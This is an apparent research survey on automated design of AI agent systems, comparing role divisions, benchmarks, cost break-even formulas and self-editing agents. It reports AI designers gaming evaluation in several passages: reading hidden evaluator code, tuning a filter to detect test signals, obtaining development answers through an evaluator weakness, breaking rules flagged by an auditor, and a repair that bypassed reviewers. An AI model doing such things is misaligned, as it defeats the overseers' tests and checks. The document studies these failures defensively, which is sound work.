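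Removing the corrector lowered MAS²'s MATH score by 6.6 points to 64.7%, slightly below the 65.6% that QwQ-32B, one of the models it was organising, scored alone. The corrector acts only after a crash or an overspend, so the drop suggests that the designs crashed or overspent on at least one question in fifteen.

The missing experiment would train one Qwen3-8B on all three agents' data and have it make all three decisions in one conversation. The closest evidence so far is the MetaAgent-X comparison, in which one shared model did slightly better than separate ones, but that model served as both the designer and the workers.

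*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* discusses why its system has three roles: a planner, an architect that turns the plan into working agents, and a monitor. The paper rejects a two-agent design because it loses independent oversight, and a four-agent design because splitting the architect added coordination without a measurable gain. It gives no scores for either alternative. Independent oversight doesn't always require another agent, since the monitor makes no model calls. It checks for problems such as a sudden jump in the number of rows, using fixed thresholds, and then continues, pauses, retries or stops the run.

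### Separating steering, building and judging

In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use EvoTrias, a system from November 2026, to evolve programs, such as a filter for noisy signals, rather than teams of agents. EvoTrias divides the decisions differently, with separate owners for steering the search, building the next candidate and judging it.

1. An agent reads the task and proposes four different approaches. Coding agents build one starting candidate from each.
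2. For each later task, a steering program picks a parent candidate to improve and a few others as inspiration. It adds relevant notes from earlier attempts.
3. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, builds and tests a new candidate from this material. If the candidate fails, the agent gets up to two more attempts, but it can't use them to improve a valid score.
4. A private evaluator returns whether the candidate is valid, its score and some summary measurements.
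5. The steering program records the result. After a large gain or loss it may request a note, and when progress stalls it asks a fresh agent for new directions.

The search stops after 50 tasks. Most of the steering is ordinary code. Within a lineage, meaning the descendants of one starting candidate, the program normally picks the parent with the highest value of

```
q_i + U_i + λ · g_i,   where   U_i = c · √( log(S + 1) / (e_i + 1) )
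```

Here q_i is the candidate's quality by rank, and g_i rises when its descendants improve on their own parents. U_i is a bonus for rarely picked candidates, in which S counts all the parents picked from this lineage and e_i counts how often the program has picked this candidate. A candidate that has never been picked gets three times the bonus of one picked eight times, although the program lowers this count for top-ranked candidates. The last two terms are weighted by c and λ, and c shrinks as the budget runs out.

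Software enforces the boundaries by checking every tool call before it runs. In one circle-packing run, the builder on task 9 had permission to read the work from tasks 1, 2, 6 and 7. When it tried to open the evaluation record of task 8, the software blocked the call and returned the reason. In another run, the software blocked an attempt to read the evaluator's source code, which the builder's instructions had already forbidden.

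EvoTrias ranked first on nine of twelve mathematical and systems problems with GLM-5.2 and on nine with Opus 5, though several of the Opus results were ties. On the mathematical problems, an EvoTrias run cost $41 on average, compared with $115 for an earlier system, CORAL, using four coding agents that both steered and built.

Ai and colleagues also used EvoTrias to improve the search code in OR-Tools, an optimisation library of about 680,000 lines. EvoTrias raised the solver's benchmark score by 13.2%, compared with 4.6% for the same coding agent working alone for 50 rounds. The comparison put the lone agent at a disadvantage, because it had to start each round from its latest valid version, even if an earlier one was better.

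A controlled experiment isolates the steering decision better. In one version, the EvoTrias program steered. In the other, the builder had access to the full history and chose the parents, wrote the shared notes and decided when to change direction. Everything else stayed the same, including the model (GLM-5.2) and the hidden evaluator. The table gives the averages of three runs on the signal-processing task.

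| | Program steers | Builder steers |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.760 ± 0.032 | 0.639 ± 0.058 |
| Tokens per run | 27.6 million | 32.8 million |
| Lineages still in use after the opening phase | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Shared notes per run | 16.3 | 44.7 |
| Notes from attempts that changed the score by under 2% | 0% | 89% |

When the builder steered, it put all its later work into the starting candidate with the highest initial score. It also reread a growing history, so it used more tokens per task, rising from about 355,000 early in the run to 605,000 near the end. On circle packing, where both versions were close to the best known result, the gap between them was small (2.634 against 2.625).

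The signal-processing gap is large, but it rests on only three runs per version. The same EvoTrias set-up averaged 0.733 in the main experiments, so 0.760 may include some luck. Early narrowing could also explain much of the loss. When Ai and colleagues let the steering program start from only one direction, it averaged 0.676, with wide variation between runs. Telling the builder to keep several lineages alive might therefore have helped it considerably, but its prompt left the strategy open, and Ai and colleagues didn't test such an instruction.

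The experiment supports moving the steering decision from the builder to a program with sensible rules. It doesn't show that a second agent would steer better than the builder did.

### Hiding the evaluator from the builder

The evidence for a separate judge is easier to interpret. Ai and colleagues ran EvoTrias and two versions of CORAL on the signal-processing task, with the evaluator's source code either hidden or readable. After a search on five fixed signals, they tested the finished filters on 25 new signals of the same kinds and on 20 from broader distributions that included new kinds of signal and noise. Each cell shows the score with the evaluator's code hidden, then readable.

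| System | Original signals | New signals, same kinds | New distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.664 → 0.793 | 0.646 → 0.750 | 0.639 → 0.705 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.708 → 0.789 | 0.716 → 0.756 | 0.731 → 0.711 |
| EvoTrias | 0.733 → 0.803 | 0.732 → 0.745 | 0.741 → 0.721 |
| Average change | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

Exposure raised the original scores by 0.093 on average, but almost none of that gain carried over to the new distributions. One filter from an exposed run estimated which of the five original signals it had received and switched to settings tuned for that type. This is one of many ways a designer can raise its score without doing the job better.

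The exposed prompts encouraged the agents to read the evaluator, so the experiment measures what happens when they read it, not how often they would do so unprompted. Reading it wasn't purely harmful. CORAL with one agent kept a gain of 0.066 on the new distributions, probably because the source code also shows what the task rewards. It is sensible to give the builder the full scoring rule but hide the test cases, roughly as EvoTrias does.

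This result should carry over well to agent design, because an agent system has to answer questions its designers never saw. That makes it much more like the signal filter than circle packing, where exposure changed the score by less than 1% because the scored case is the whole task.

The steering result is less certain to transfer to agent systems, because their scores can vary from run to run, whereas a filter tested on fixed signals gets a repeatable score. Rules that favour high scores may therefore favour lucky designs, and testing each design several times costs money. The result could still apply to searches such as AFlow, which already uses a formula to pick the next workflow to change. MAS² has no comparable search to steer when it answers a question.

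EvoTrias also has one coding agent do all the building, so its results are not evidence for separating the generator from the implementer, which is MAS²'s most distinctive division.

### The case for a single designer

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave both steering and building to one agent and applied this arrangement to agent design itself. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, writes new harnesses for a fixed model and can search a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every earlier harness. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each round of proposals.

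Lee and colleagues varied what the designer could read while it built harnesses for text classification. When it could read the full logs, its median harness scored 50.0% on the questions used in the search. When it could read only scores and code, the median was 34.6%, and adding written summaries of the logs raised the median only to 34.9%. Even the best harness designed without the full logs scored below the median harness designed with them.

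The best argument against handoffs between designers is that an agent that summarizes its diagnosis of failures for another agent may leave out the detail the next design needs. The MAS² corrector has a similar problem, since it works from little more than the broken program and its error log.

One search from the paper shows how a designer can use the full history. The designer's first two harnesses for a set of command-line tasks combined structural fixes with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than the starting point. The designer suspected the shared prompt and tested the structural fixes without it. It later switched to a safer addition, which produced the best harness of the run.

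In EvoTrias, by contrast, the builder did worse when it had the full history and control of the search. Differences between the experiments may explain this. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee and colleagues changed only the information the designer received, while in EvoTrias, Ai and colleagues also changed who controlled the search. The designer in *Meta-Harness* also used a different model and could study detailed logs of an agent's behaviour, whereas a signal filter produces little more than measurements. A strong designer with informative logs may steer well without the firmer rules that a weaker one may need. Nobody seems to have run both arrangements on the same agent-design task.

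Neither system let the builder judge its own work. Lee and colleagues kept the test results from the designer, and the designer's chosen classification harness scored 48.6% on the test questions, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. The command-line tasks were an exception, because they used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the final score. They checked the code for task-specific answers, but the command-line result is still weaker evidence.

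A single designer can also make repairs that cross the boundaries between roles. In *EvoMAS* (2026), one model read the logs of a five-stage software team and found that three planning agents wrote long specifications while only the engineer read files and wrote patches. It replaced the team with one planner, two or three independent workers and a judge. *ABSTRAL* (2026) likewise uses one meta-agent to build the system and analyse its failures. If an agent performs poorly at incompatible jobs, the meta-agent creates a specialist for one of them. The MAS² corrector's printed rules would forbid both changes.

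Studies of agent teams that solve tasks rather than design systems suggest the same conclusion. *PACE* (2026) pools earlier comparisons and finds that multi-agent systems scored 0.051 lower on average than single models that sampled several answers. The gap shrank to 0.012 in comparisons that controlled the amount of thinking or the number of iterations. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic tied with one agent at 73.9% on 134 simulated household tasks, even when the team used two to three times the compute.

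Teams have an advantage when there is too much material for a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly. In simulations for *OrchBench* (2026), teams' average quality advantage fell from 0.302 to 0.007 as the context limit rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. A second agent may be unnecessary even with long inputs, because in the mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), one agent gets the same benefit by clearing its context between independent parts of a task.

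The length of the job therefore matters for a designing team. A MAS² design is a short Python program that fits easily into one context, so splitting it across three agents gains little. A long search produces far more text, up to 10 million tokens from a single evaluation in *Meta-Harness*, but the designer there handles this by searching the files and reading only what it needs.

Better models may also remove the need for some roles. In March 2026 Anthropic described a planner, a builder and an evaluator that together developed complete applications. Given a one-sentence request for a game maker, the team produced a working game, while a single agent's game ignored the player's input. The team cost over 20 times as much. This was one request, and the single agent lacked both a planner and an evaluator, so the example can't show which role made the difference.

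The post gives a good reason for keeping the evaluator separate: agents tended to praise their own work, and it was easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder self-critical. The evaluator still needed several rounds of tuning, because at first it found real bugs and then reasoned that the work should be approved anyway. When Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the developer dropped the division into short stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks that the new model handled reliably.

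### Who should hold which rights

Of all the decisions, judging the design most needs to be assigned to an agent other than the builder. A builder that can see the test cases or set its own score can raise the score without improving the design, and a more capable builder may be better at doing this. The MAS² repair that bypassed both reviewers shows that permissions and safety checks need similar protection.

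The case for separate steering is weaker. A program is an easy way to keep the search from narrowing too early, but a strong designer with full logs may not need it. Separating the generator, the implementer and the corrector has the least support, since the best structure depends partly on the models used in it, and a good repair may change both the structure and the models. One capable agent can hold all three roles, as long as it doesn't also get the rights in the last three rows of the table below. The table suggests a division based on this evidence, and no single system uses all of it.

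| Role | May read | May change | May approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The task, the scoring rule, and earlier designs with their development scores and full logs | The agents, their order, their messages and the tools they request | Nothing; it submits designs |
| Implementer | The template, measured results for each model, and the permission limits | Models, instructions and tool settings within those limits | That the system starts and its parts fit together |
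| Corrector | The user's question, the program, the agents' outputs and the error log | The target system, except its required checks and permissions | A retry within the budget |
| Steering program | The validity and development scores of all candidates, and the notes | Which designs to develop next and which notes to share | Whether the search continues |
| Evaluator | The finished system, the hidden questions and their answers | Nothing in the target system | Whether a design is valid, and its score |
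| Responsible person | Everything | The goal, the budget, the permissions and the tests | New permissions, the removal of a check, and release |

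## Testing whether the built systems are good and worth their cost

A built system is worth using only if it answers new questions better than something a person could set up in an afternoon, and by enough to justify the cost of designing it. A good score during development isn't enough to show this.

### What a sound test needs

A designer needs a held-out test in addition to its development tasks, partly because an agent can score well on the development tasks by luck. Suppose a designer writes 30 agents that would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and tries each on 100 development questions. If their scores vary independently, the best one will score about 70%. The designer will pick that agent, but it will score about 60% on new questions.

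Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) saw a similar drop in practice in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. In most runs, the submitted harness's score on the hidden test was lower than the best validation score from the search, although differences between the validation and test questions could also explain this.

Testers should run each built system more than once. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) report in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* that rerunning an unchanged team of agents changes the outcome on about a third of their validation problems. Testers should also repeat the design process, because the same designer can produce a good agent in one run and a broken one in the next.

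A system built by agents should be compared with a human-built system that someone has worked on seriously, since almost any change improves a careless one. Both should also have the same budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) says a team should be compared with the best single agent on the same total budget. Otherwise, a team that calls a model ten times may do better only because it gets ten attempts instead of one.

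### The Meta-Agent Challenge

In June 2026 Lu and colleagues published the Meta-Agent Challenge, which meets most of these conditions. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, has to write a program that solves problems in one of five domains. The agent gets 12 hours for mathematics, science or competitive programming, and 24 hours for software repair or command-line work. During that time it can submit its program for a score on the development tasks.

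The evaluator runs in its own container, an isolated software environment, where it stores the answers, runs the submitted programs and enforces the limits on their use of language models. The finished programs call Qwen3-8B in the first three domains and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other two, whichever model wrote them, so a designer can't win by having its program call a stronger model.

Lu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and open models from the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. They did not test every model in every domain, but ran 39 combinations of model and domain three times each.

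| Domain | Development tasks | Hidden test | Human baseline | Best designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 60 problems, AIME 2022–2023 | 60 problems, AIME 2024–2025 | 73.3% | 78.3%, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Graduate science | 591 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 questions from GPQA | 59.7% | 57.2%, Opus 4.6 |
| Competitive programming | 732 problems | 323 problems | 55.5% | 55.7%, Opus 4.6 |
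| Software repair | 250 tasks from SWE-Bench | 250 other tasks from SWE-Bench | 63.7% | 60.9%, Opus 4.7 |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 32.6% | 39.3%, Opus 4.7 |

Only five of the 39 combinations beat the human baseline, and most of the wins were small. Opus 4.6 led by less than one problem on average in both maths and programming. Sonnet 4.6 led by three maths problems out of 60, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about two command-line tasks out of 89. Only Opus 4.7's lead of six command-line tasks looks substantial.

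The "human baseline" is harder to beat in some domains than in others. For software repair and command-line work, it is Terminus-2, the stronger of two agent frameworks built by engineers. Opus 4.7 did beat the other, OpenHands, on software repair, by 60.9% to 54.4%. In the three reasoning domains, the baseline appears to be a minimal agent with a standard prompt, which Lu and colleagues describe as a lower bound on what a simple program can achieve. The results there are more worrying, because most designers spent hours producing something worse than a baseline they could have matched by submitting a plain prompt.

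Science may have been an unusually awkward case because its development questions came from a different exam than its test questions, and a design that suits one exam may not suit the other.

The designers were also unreliable. In 13 of the 39 combinations, the standard deviation across the three runs was above 10 percentage points, while no human baseline varied by more than 5.3 points. Sonnet 4.6's three science agents scored 56.5%, 58.5% and zero. Lu and colleagues traced several of the zero scores to programs that lost everything when time ran out because they didn't save partial answers. A developer could avoid most such failures by running the designer several times and keeping the agent with the best development score, but this multiplies the design cost.

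The best designs were simple. In the reasoning domains, they asked the model several times with varied prompts, took a majority vote, ran code where it helped, and adjusted their effort to the remaining time. None used tree search or divided the work between a planner and workers. The best agents for software and command-line work were single loops with a few tools. Opus 4.7's top software agent searched the code for names mentioned in the bug report before its first model call, blocked edits to test files, and checked its changes for syntax errors before finishing.

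Weak designers often stopped too early or spent their time fixing small faults in a poor plan. Designers that worked longer and waited longer between evaluations tended to do better, while the number of evaluations had little relation to how well they did. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because stronger models work that way.

An auditing model flagged five runs for attempts to cheat. None of the attempts raised a test score, because the separate containers, the locked test and the controls on model access blocked them. Lu and colleagues therefore kept these runs in the averages. While they were building the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex also obtained the development answers through a weakness in the evaluator, but these did not help on the hidden test.

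To check the auditor, researchers gave eight designers a task but no valid access to the model that the finished agent needed. Seven of them broke the rules, and the auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight runs. The result is encouraging, but eight runs is a small sample, and subtler cheating may be harder to detect.

### Newer models as designers

Nobody seems to have published Meta-Agent Challenge scores for models released since. The closest evidence comes from HarnessOpt-Bench, which Ursekar and colleagues published in August 2026. In this benchmark, designer agents start with a working harness and try to improve it, using development tasks that return full results and validation tasks that return only a total score. They can run each set in full four times. The final score comes from hidden tasks, with three attempts at each.

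Ursekar and colleagues measure the share of the possible improvement that a designer achieves:

```
gain = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)
```

A gain of 0.5 means the new harness closed half the gap between the starting score and a perfect score. The table shows the gains when every designer used the same coding software.

| Task | Starting score | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
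|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about office documents | 34.1% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Research in a fixed set of documents | 46.2% | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Command-line work | 24.1% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Opus 5 raised the three scores to about 76%, 72% and 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on office documents rose from 0.29 to 0.49 when it used OpenAI's own coding software. On the same task, the gain rose from 0.03 to 0.49 across five successive GPT releases and, less steadily, from 0.37 to 0.59 across five Claude Opus releases.

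Models are getting better at this work, but the starting harnesses were deliberately basic and did no better than the weakest open-source alternatives. The gains therefore don't show that Opus 5 can beat a harness an expert has spent weeks improving.

In HarnessOpt-Bench, designers that spent more of their time reading evaluation output tended to gain less. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that designers need full logs, but the benchmark's designers requested the most detailed logs only 16 times in 111 runs, so it offers little evidence about how much those logs help. Designers that tried changes to more parts of the harness tended to gain more.

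### When a design repays its cost

A better agent may not be worth the money spent finding it. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) studied this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* by comparing three ways of using the archive in Hu and colleagues' method. Each experiment had three runs, and in each run GPT-4o designed 30 agents and GPT-3.5 ran them.

| What the designer saw | Average test score on four datasets |
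|---|---|
| No search; the best of seven hand-made agents | 49.0 |
| The hand-made agents and all its earlier designs | 52.2 |
| Only the seven hand-made agents | 55.9 |
| The seven best agents so far | 55.2 |

The designer did worse when it saw all its earlier designs than when it saw none. Its prompts also grew longer and more expensive with each round. On the training questions, showing it only the best designs gave slightly higher scores than showing it none, but the lead disappeared on the test. The ranking of those two methods is uncertain because there were only three runs and their results varied widely.

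El and colleagues also found that the designs tended to succeed on the same questions, which leaves less to gain from picking a different agent for each question. Their main measure overstates this overlap for accurate agents. Two agents that are each right 75% of the time score about 0.75 out of 1 for similarity even if their successes are unrelated. But a second measure without this bias gave similar trends.

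The designed agents usually cost more to run than the hand-made ones, in addition to the cost of the search. To find when a design pays for itself, let D be the design cost, c an agent's cost per question, and p the share of questions that it answers correctly. After n questions, the old agent has cost n·c_old and given n·p_old correct answers. The new agent has cost D + n·c_new and given n·p_new correct answers. The two have the same cost per correct answer when

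```
c_old / p_old = (D + n · c_new) / (n · p_new)
```

Solving for n gives the break-even number of questions:

```
n = D / ( c_old · p_new / p_old − c_new )
```

The first term in the brackets is the cost of using the old agent to get as many correct answers as the new agent gives per question. The full expression in the brackets is therefore the saving per question.

Suppose the design costs $15. The old agent costs $0.010 per question and is right 60% of the time, while the new one costs $0.011 and is right 75% of the time. Then

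```
saving per question = 0.010 · 0.75 / 0.60 − 0.011 = 0.0015
n = 15 / 0.0015 = 10,000
```

At that point, the old agent would have cost $100 for 6,000 correct answers, and the new one $125 for 7,500. Both would have cost about 1.67 cents per correct answer.

Small changes in the figures matter a great deal.

| New agent's cost per question | New agent's accuracy | Saving per question | Break-even |
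|---|---|---|---|
| $0.011 | 75% | $0.0015 | 10,000 questions |
| $0.012 | 75% | $0.0005 | 30,000 questions |
| $0.011 | 69% | $0.0005 | 30,000 questions |
| $0.013 | 75% | −$0.0005 | Never |
| $0.001 | 60% | $0.0090 | About 1,700 questions |

The new agent can't recover its design cost, however many questions it answers, if its running cost rises by at least as large a proportion as its accuracy. Here accuracy rises by a quarter, from 60% to 75%, so the new agent must cost less than $0.0125 per question, a quarter more than the old agent's $0.01. At $0.013, each correct answer costs more than before, even without counting the design cost.

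The third row shows why a small test can mislead a buyer. El and colleagues used 200 test questions for most datasets. On a test that size, an agent that scores 75% could easily have a true accuracy of 69%, which would triple the break-even number.

In experiments on four datasets, the search paid for itself on two, reading comprehension (DROP) and general knowledge (MMLU), after about 15,000 questions, and only when the designer agent wasn't shown its earlier designs. On the other two, multilingual maths and graduate science, the search didn't pay for itself at any number of questions.

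On maths, the designed agents raised the score from 38.4% to 51.8%, so by the formula they can have failed to pay for themselves only if they also cost at least a third more to run. Yet many users would pay a third more for 13 extra correct answers per hundred. Like the MAS² training reward, cost per correct answer leaves out the harm that wrong answers do, and El and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis best suits tasks with reliable checking.

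If a correct answer is worth v dollars to the user, the break-even number becomes

```
n = D / ( v · (p_new − p_old) − (c_new − c_old) )
```

If a correct answer is worth $1 (v = $1), the $15 design breaks even after about 101 questions. The version that costs $0.013 per question never breaks even on the first measure, but here it does so after about 102. So whether the design is worth its cost depends heavily on the value of a correct answer, which a benchmark can't determine.

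For a system like MAS², the design cost recurs with every question, so it is part of c_new. D includes only the cost of training the designers.

### Single agents with the same budget

Many designers build teams of agents, so it matters whether teams beat a single agent on the same budget. Tran and Kiela tested this by limiting the tokens that models could use for reasoning. Either one agent got the whole allowance or a team shared it. They tried five kinds of team on questions that require several facts. The table shows the results averaged over four models and two benchmarks.

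| Token limit | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0%, debate |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0%, debate |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8%, debate |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3%, debate |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0%, debate |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3%, separate roles |

With a budget of 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams have room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent does better, though its lead is tiny at the largest budget. It also uses far less of its token budget than the teams do.

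Debate clearly beat a single agent in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark, debate scored 47.0% at the 5,000-token limit, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. Gemini tended to stop reasoning early when it worked alone, and a prompt asking for more analysis before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Most of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more of the token allowance.

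Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's agents write from C. Then

```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it came from, so an ideal reader of the full text does at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary. Real models aren't ideal readers, and the inequality doesn't directly cover teams whose members all read the full question. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random tokens, the single agent stayed ahead of a chain of agents. At 70%, the chain did better.

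In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six automatic design systems, including AFlow, MAS-Zero and Hu and colleagues' method, with a vote over five answers from one model. The vote usually did at least as well, often for less than a tenth of the cost. On four standard benchmarks, the designed systems made large gains only on very hard maths problems with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

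The designs explain some of this. Seven of AFlow's 14 final workflows just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven did worse than the five-answer vote. In MAS-Zero, the judge chose an answer from the redesign rounds less than 15% of the time on some models and tended to pick whichever candidates came first.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task to suit teams, in which the solver searches long tables of share prices to find when each investor reached a profit target. With GPT-5, the vote scored 57.0%, and the best automatic system scored six points more at 1.9 times the cost. A team designed by the researchers scored 96.5% at about the same cost as the vote. It handled each investor separately, gave its calculating agents only the relevant prices, and used ordinary code for the final comparison. The researchers had an advantage over any automatic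 designer because they had also written the task, but their result shows that a much better team design was possible than those the automatic systems produced.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a team of agents with a single agent in customer service, using six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. In the team, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. They based the team's token limit on what a single agent had used. The team scored 28 points lower on average. This is better evidence against this particular team than against teams in general, because the team had a serious handicap. The agent that planned the work never saw the tool descriptions, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written.

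Researchers can also disagree about what counts as an equal budget. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Yang and Shi limited only written tokens, because counting all tokens would mostly penalise the team for giving several agents the same instructions. But users pay for input too, so the team could look worse in a comparison by price.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that a single agent using a weaker model completed 72.7% of business tasks at $0.56 per attempt. Adding a separate planner raised the completion rate slightly but increased the cost to $0.80 per attempt. The single agent therefore cost about $0.77 per completed task, less than the pair would have cost even if it had completed every task. If a completed task is worth several dollars, though, even a small improvement could justify the planner.

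Pooled results mostly favour single agents too, but they depend heavily on a few studies. In *PACE*, 180 of the 516 multi-agent configurations come from the study with the lowest average.

### Why better models may change the result

An automated designer can build a single agent, so evidence against teams of agents isn't necessarily evidence against automated design. The best designers in the Meta-Agent Challenge mostly built simple loops and voting schemes.

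People who expect automated design to beat hand design often cite the history of machine learning. El and colleagues, despite their critical results, cite Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods based on search and learning eventually outperform hand-designed solutions. On this view, the results of 2025 and early 2026 were weak mainly because the AI systems doing the designing were weak.

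Progress between two Claude models supports this. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Opus 4.6's command-line agents averaged 26.2% and Opus 4.7's averaged 39.3%, and the newer model finished in 46% less time. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Lee and colleagues' automatically designed harness scored 37.6% on the same benchmark, ranking first among agents using Haiku 4.5. The search that produced this harness had used the test tasks. Opus 4.7 did slightly better with the same small model and a hidden test, although other details of the set-ups may differ. *SoL-Pi* (2026) also kept its final test separate from its search and reports preliminary evidence that the improvements carry over to new environments.

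Automated design can also save money by making a cheap model good enough for the job. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) uses a frontier model to adapt harnesses to small models, aiming to cut an agent's cost by 90%. If accuracy stays the same, that saving matches the last row of the break-even table, where a $15 design pays for itself after about 1,700 questions. The paper also finds that less capable models are harder to improve this way, so the cheapest model may not be the best choice.

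Better components may also help. In *Unified-MAS* (2026), a model first writes operators for a particular domain, and an existing system then assembles them. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the operators, MAS² running on GPT-5 mini improved from 23.6 to 32.7 and cost 15% less. When GPT-5 mini wrote them, MAS² reached 30.6 but cost 78% more.

Teams may also improve with practice. Hwang and colleagues let agents revise their own instructions and their team's structure, and some of the resulting teams beat a strong agent that had developed alone. The largest gain across a wide range of combinations was 25 points, though teams could send twice as many messages as a lone agent. Letting a team evolve rarely helped by itself, and the successful teams tended to hand control to their most capable member.

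Better models also improve the alternatives, which is the main difficulty for the optimists. When Tran and Kiela compared successive Gemini models, the single agent and the chain of agents both improved, but the chain never gained a consistent lead. A designer agent has to improve faster than the plain prompt or simple vote its system must beat. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that automatic harness improvement doesn't reliably beat sampling more answers on the same budget.

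Researchers also disagree about which models gain most from teams. Kim and colleagues found that teams help when a single agent scores below about 45% and hurt above that. Jwalapuram and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with gains mainly for strong models, and suggest that a model needs a certain ability level before it can benefit from a complex design. Yang and Shi tested Kim and colleagues' rule, but their results varied too much between models and domains to settle the question.

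## Letting the designers change themselves

So far, the agents that design agent systems have improved mainly because AI companies released better models. A recursive system would make some of that progress itself by redesigning its own designer agent. Ren and colleagues recount that I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1966, in which machines design ever more capable successors. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

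Researchers also use the word "recursive" for much more modest systems, which differ in what stays fixed while they run. The designers in MAS² and in Hu and colleagues' search stay the same. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own code, while a fixed outer loop selects the versions to keep. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), one agent solves tasks and then rewrites the harness it runs on. The agent in *Hyperagents* can also edit its procedure for making improvements.

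| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MAS² | The target system | The generator, implementer and corrector |
| Hu and colleagues' search | The target agents | The meta-agent, the archive loop and the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own prompts, tools and workflow | The step that proposes improvements, the choice of parents and the tests |
| Xu's harness | The whole harness, for both solving and editing | The update instructions, the acceptance checks and the software that runs commands |
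| Hyperagents | The task-solving agent and the agent that edits it | The choice of parents, the evaluator, the tasks and the number of rounds |

The language models also stay fixed in all five while they run. But training a model inside the loop doesn't by itself make a system recursive. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) alternate between rewriting an agent's harness and training its model. They call the system "self improving", but the agent that chooses the updates runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and never changes.

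### An agent that edits its own code

The original Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a practical agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues test each change instead.

1. The outer loop picks a parent from an archive. The archive starts with a single coding agent that can run shell commands and overwrite whole files.
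2. A separate model, o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The most promising versions attempt 200 in total.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

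```
w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (α − 0.5)))  ·  1 / (1 + n)
```

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50% and has three such children gets a weight of 0.125. One that solved 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the loop picks the weaker agent about twice as often. This keeps unpromising lines alive, and the final agent's ancestors include two that scored below their own parents.

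One of the most productive edits replaced the tool that overwrote whole files. The new tool replaces a single passage and fails if that passage is missing or appears more than once. Many later versions built on this edit.

The table compares the full method with versions that each lack one part, after 80 rounds on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages.

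| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full run gained 30 points on SWE-bench, compared with 19 for a run with a fixed designer, so self-editing added 11. The archive made a larger difference, because an agent that edited itself without one barely improved. The full run cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the fixed designer. Equal spending might have narrowed the gap, although the fixed designer's gains had tapered off early.

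These scores come from the tasks that guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the final agent scored 30.7%, still about twice the starting agent's 14.2%.

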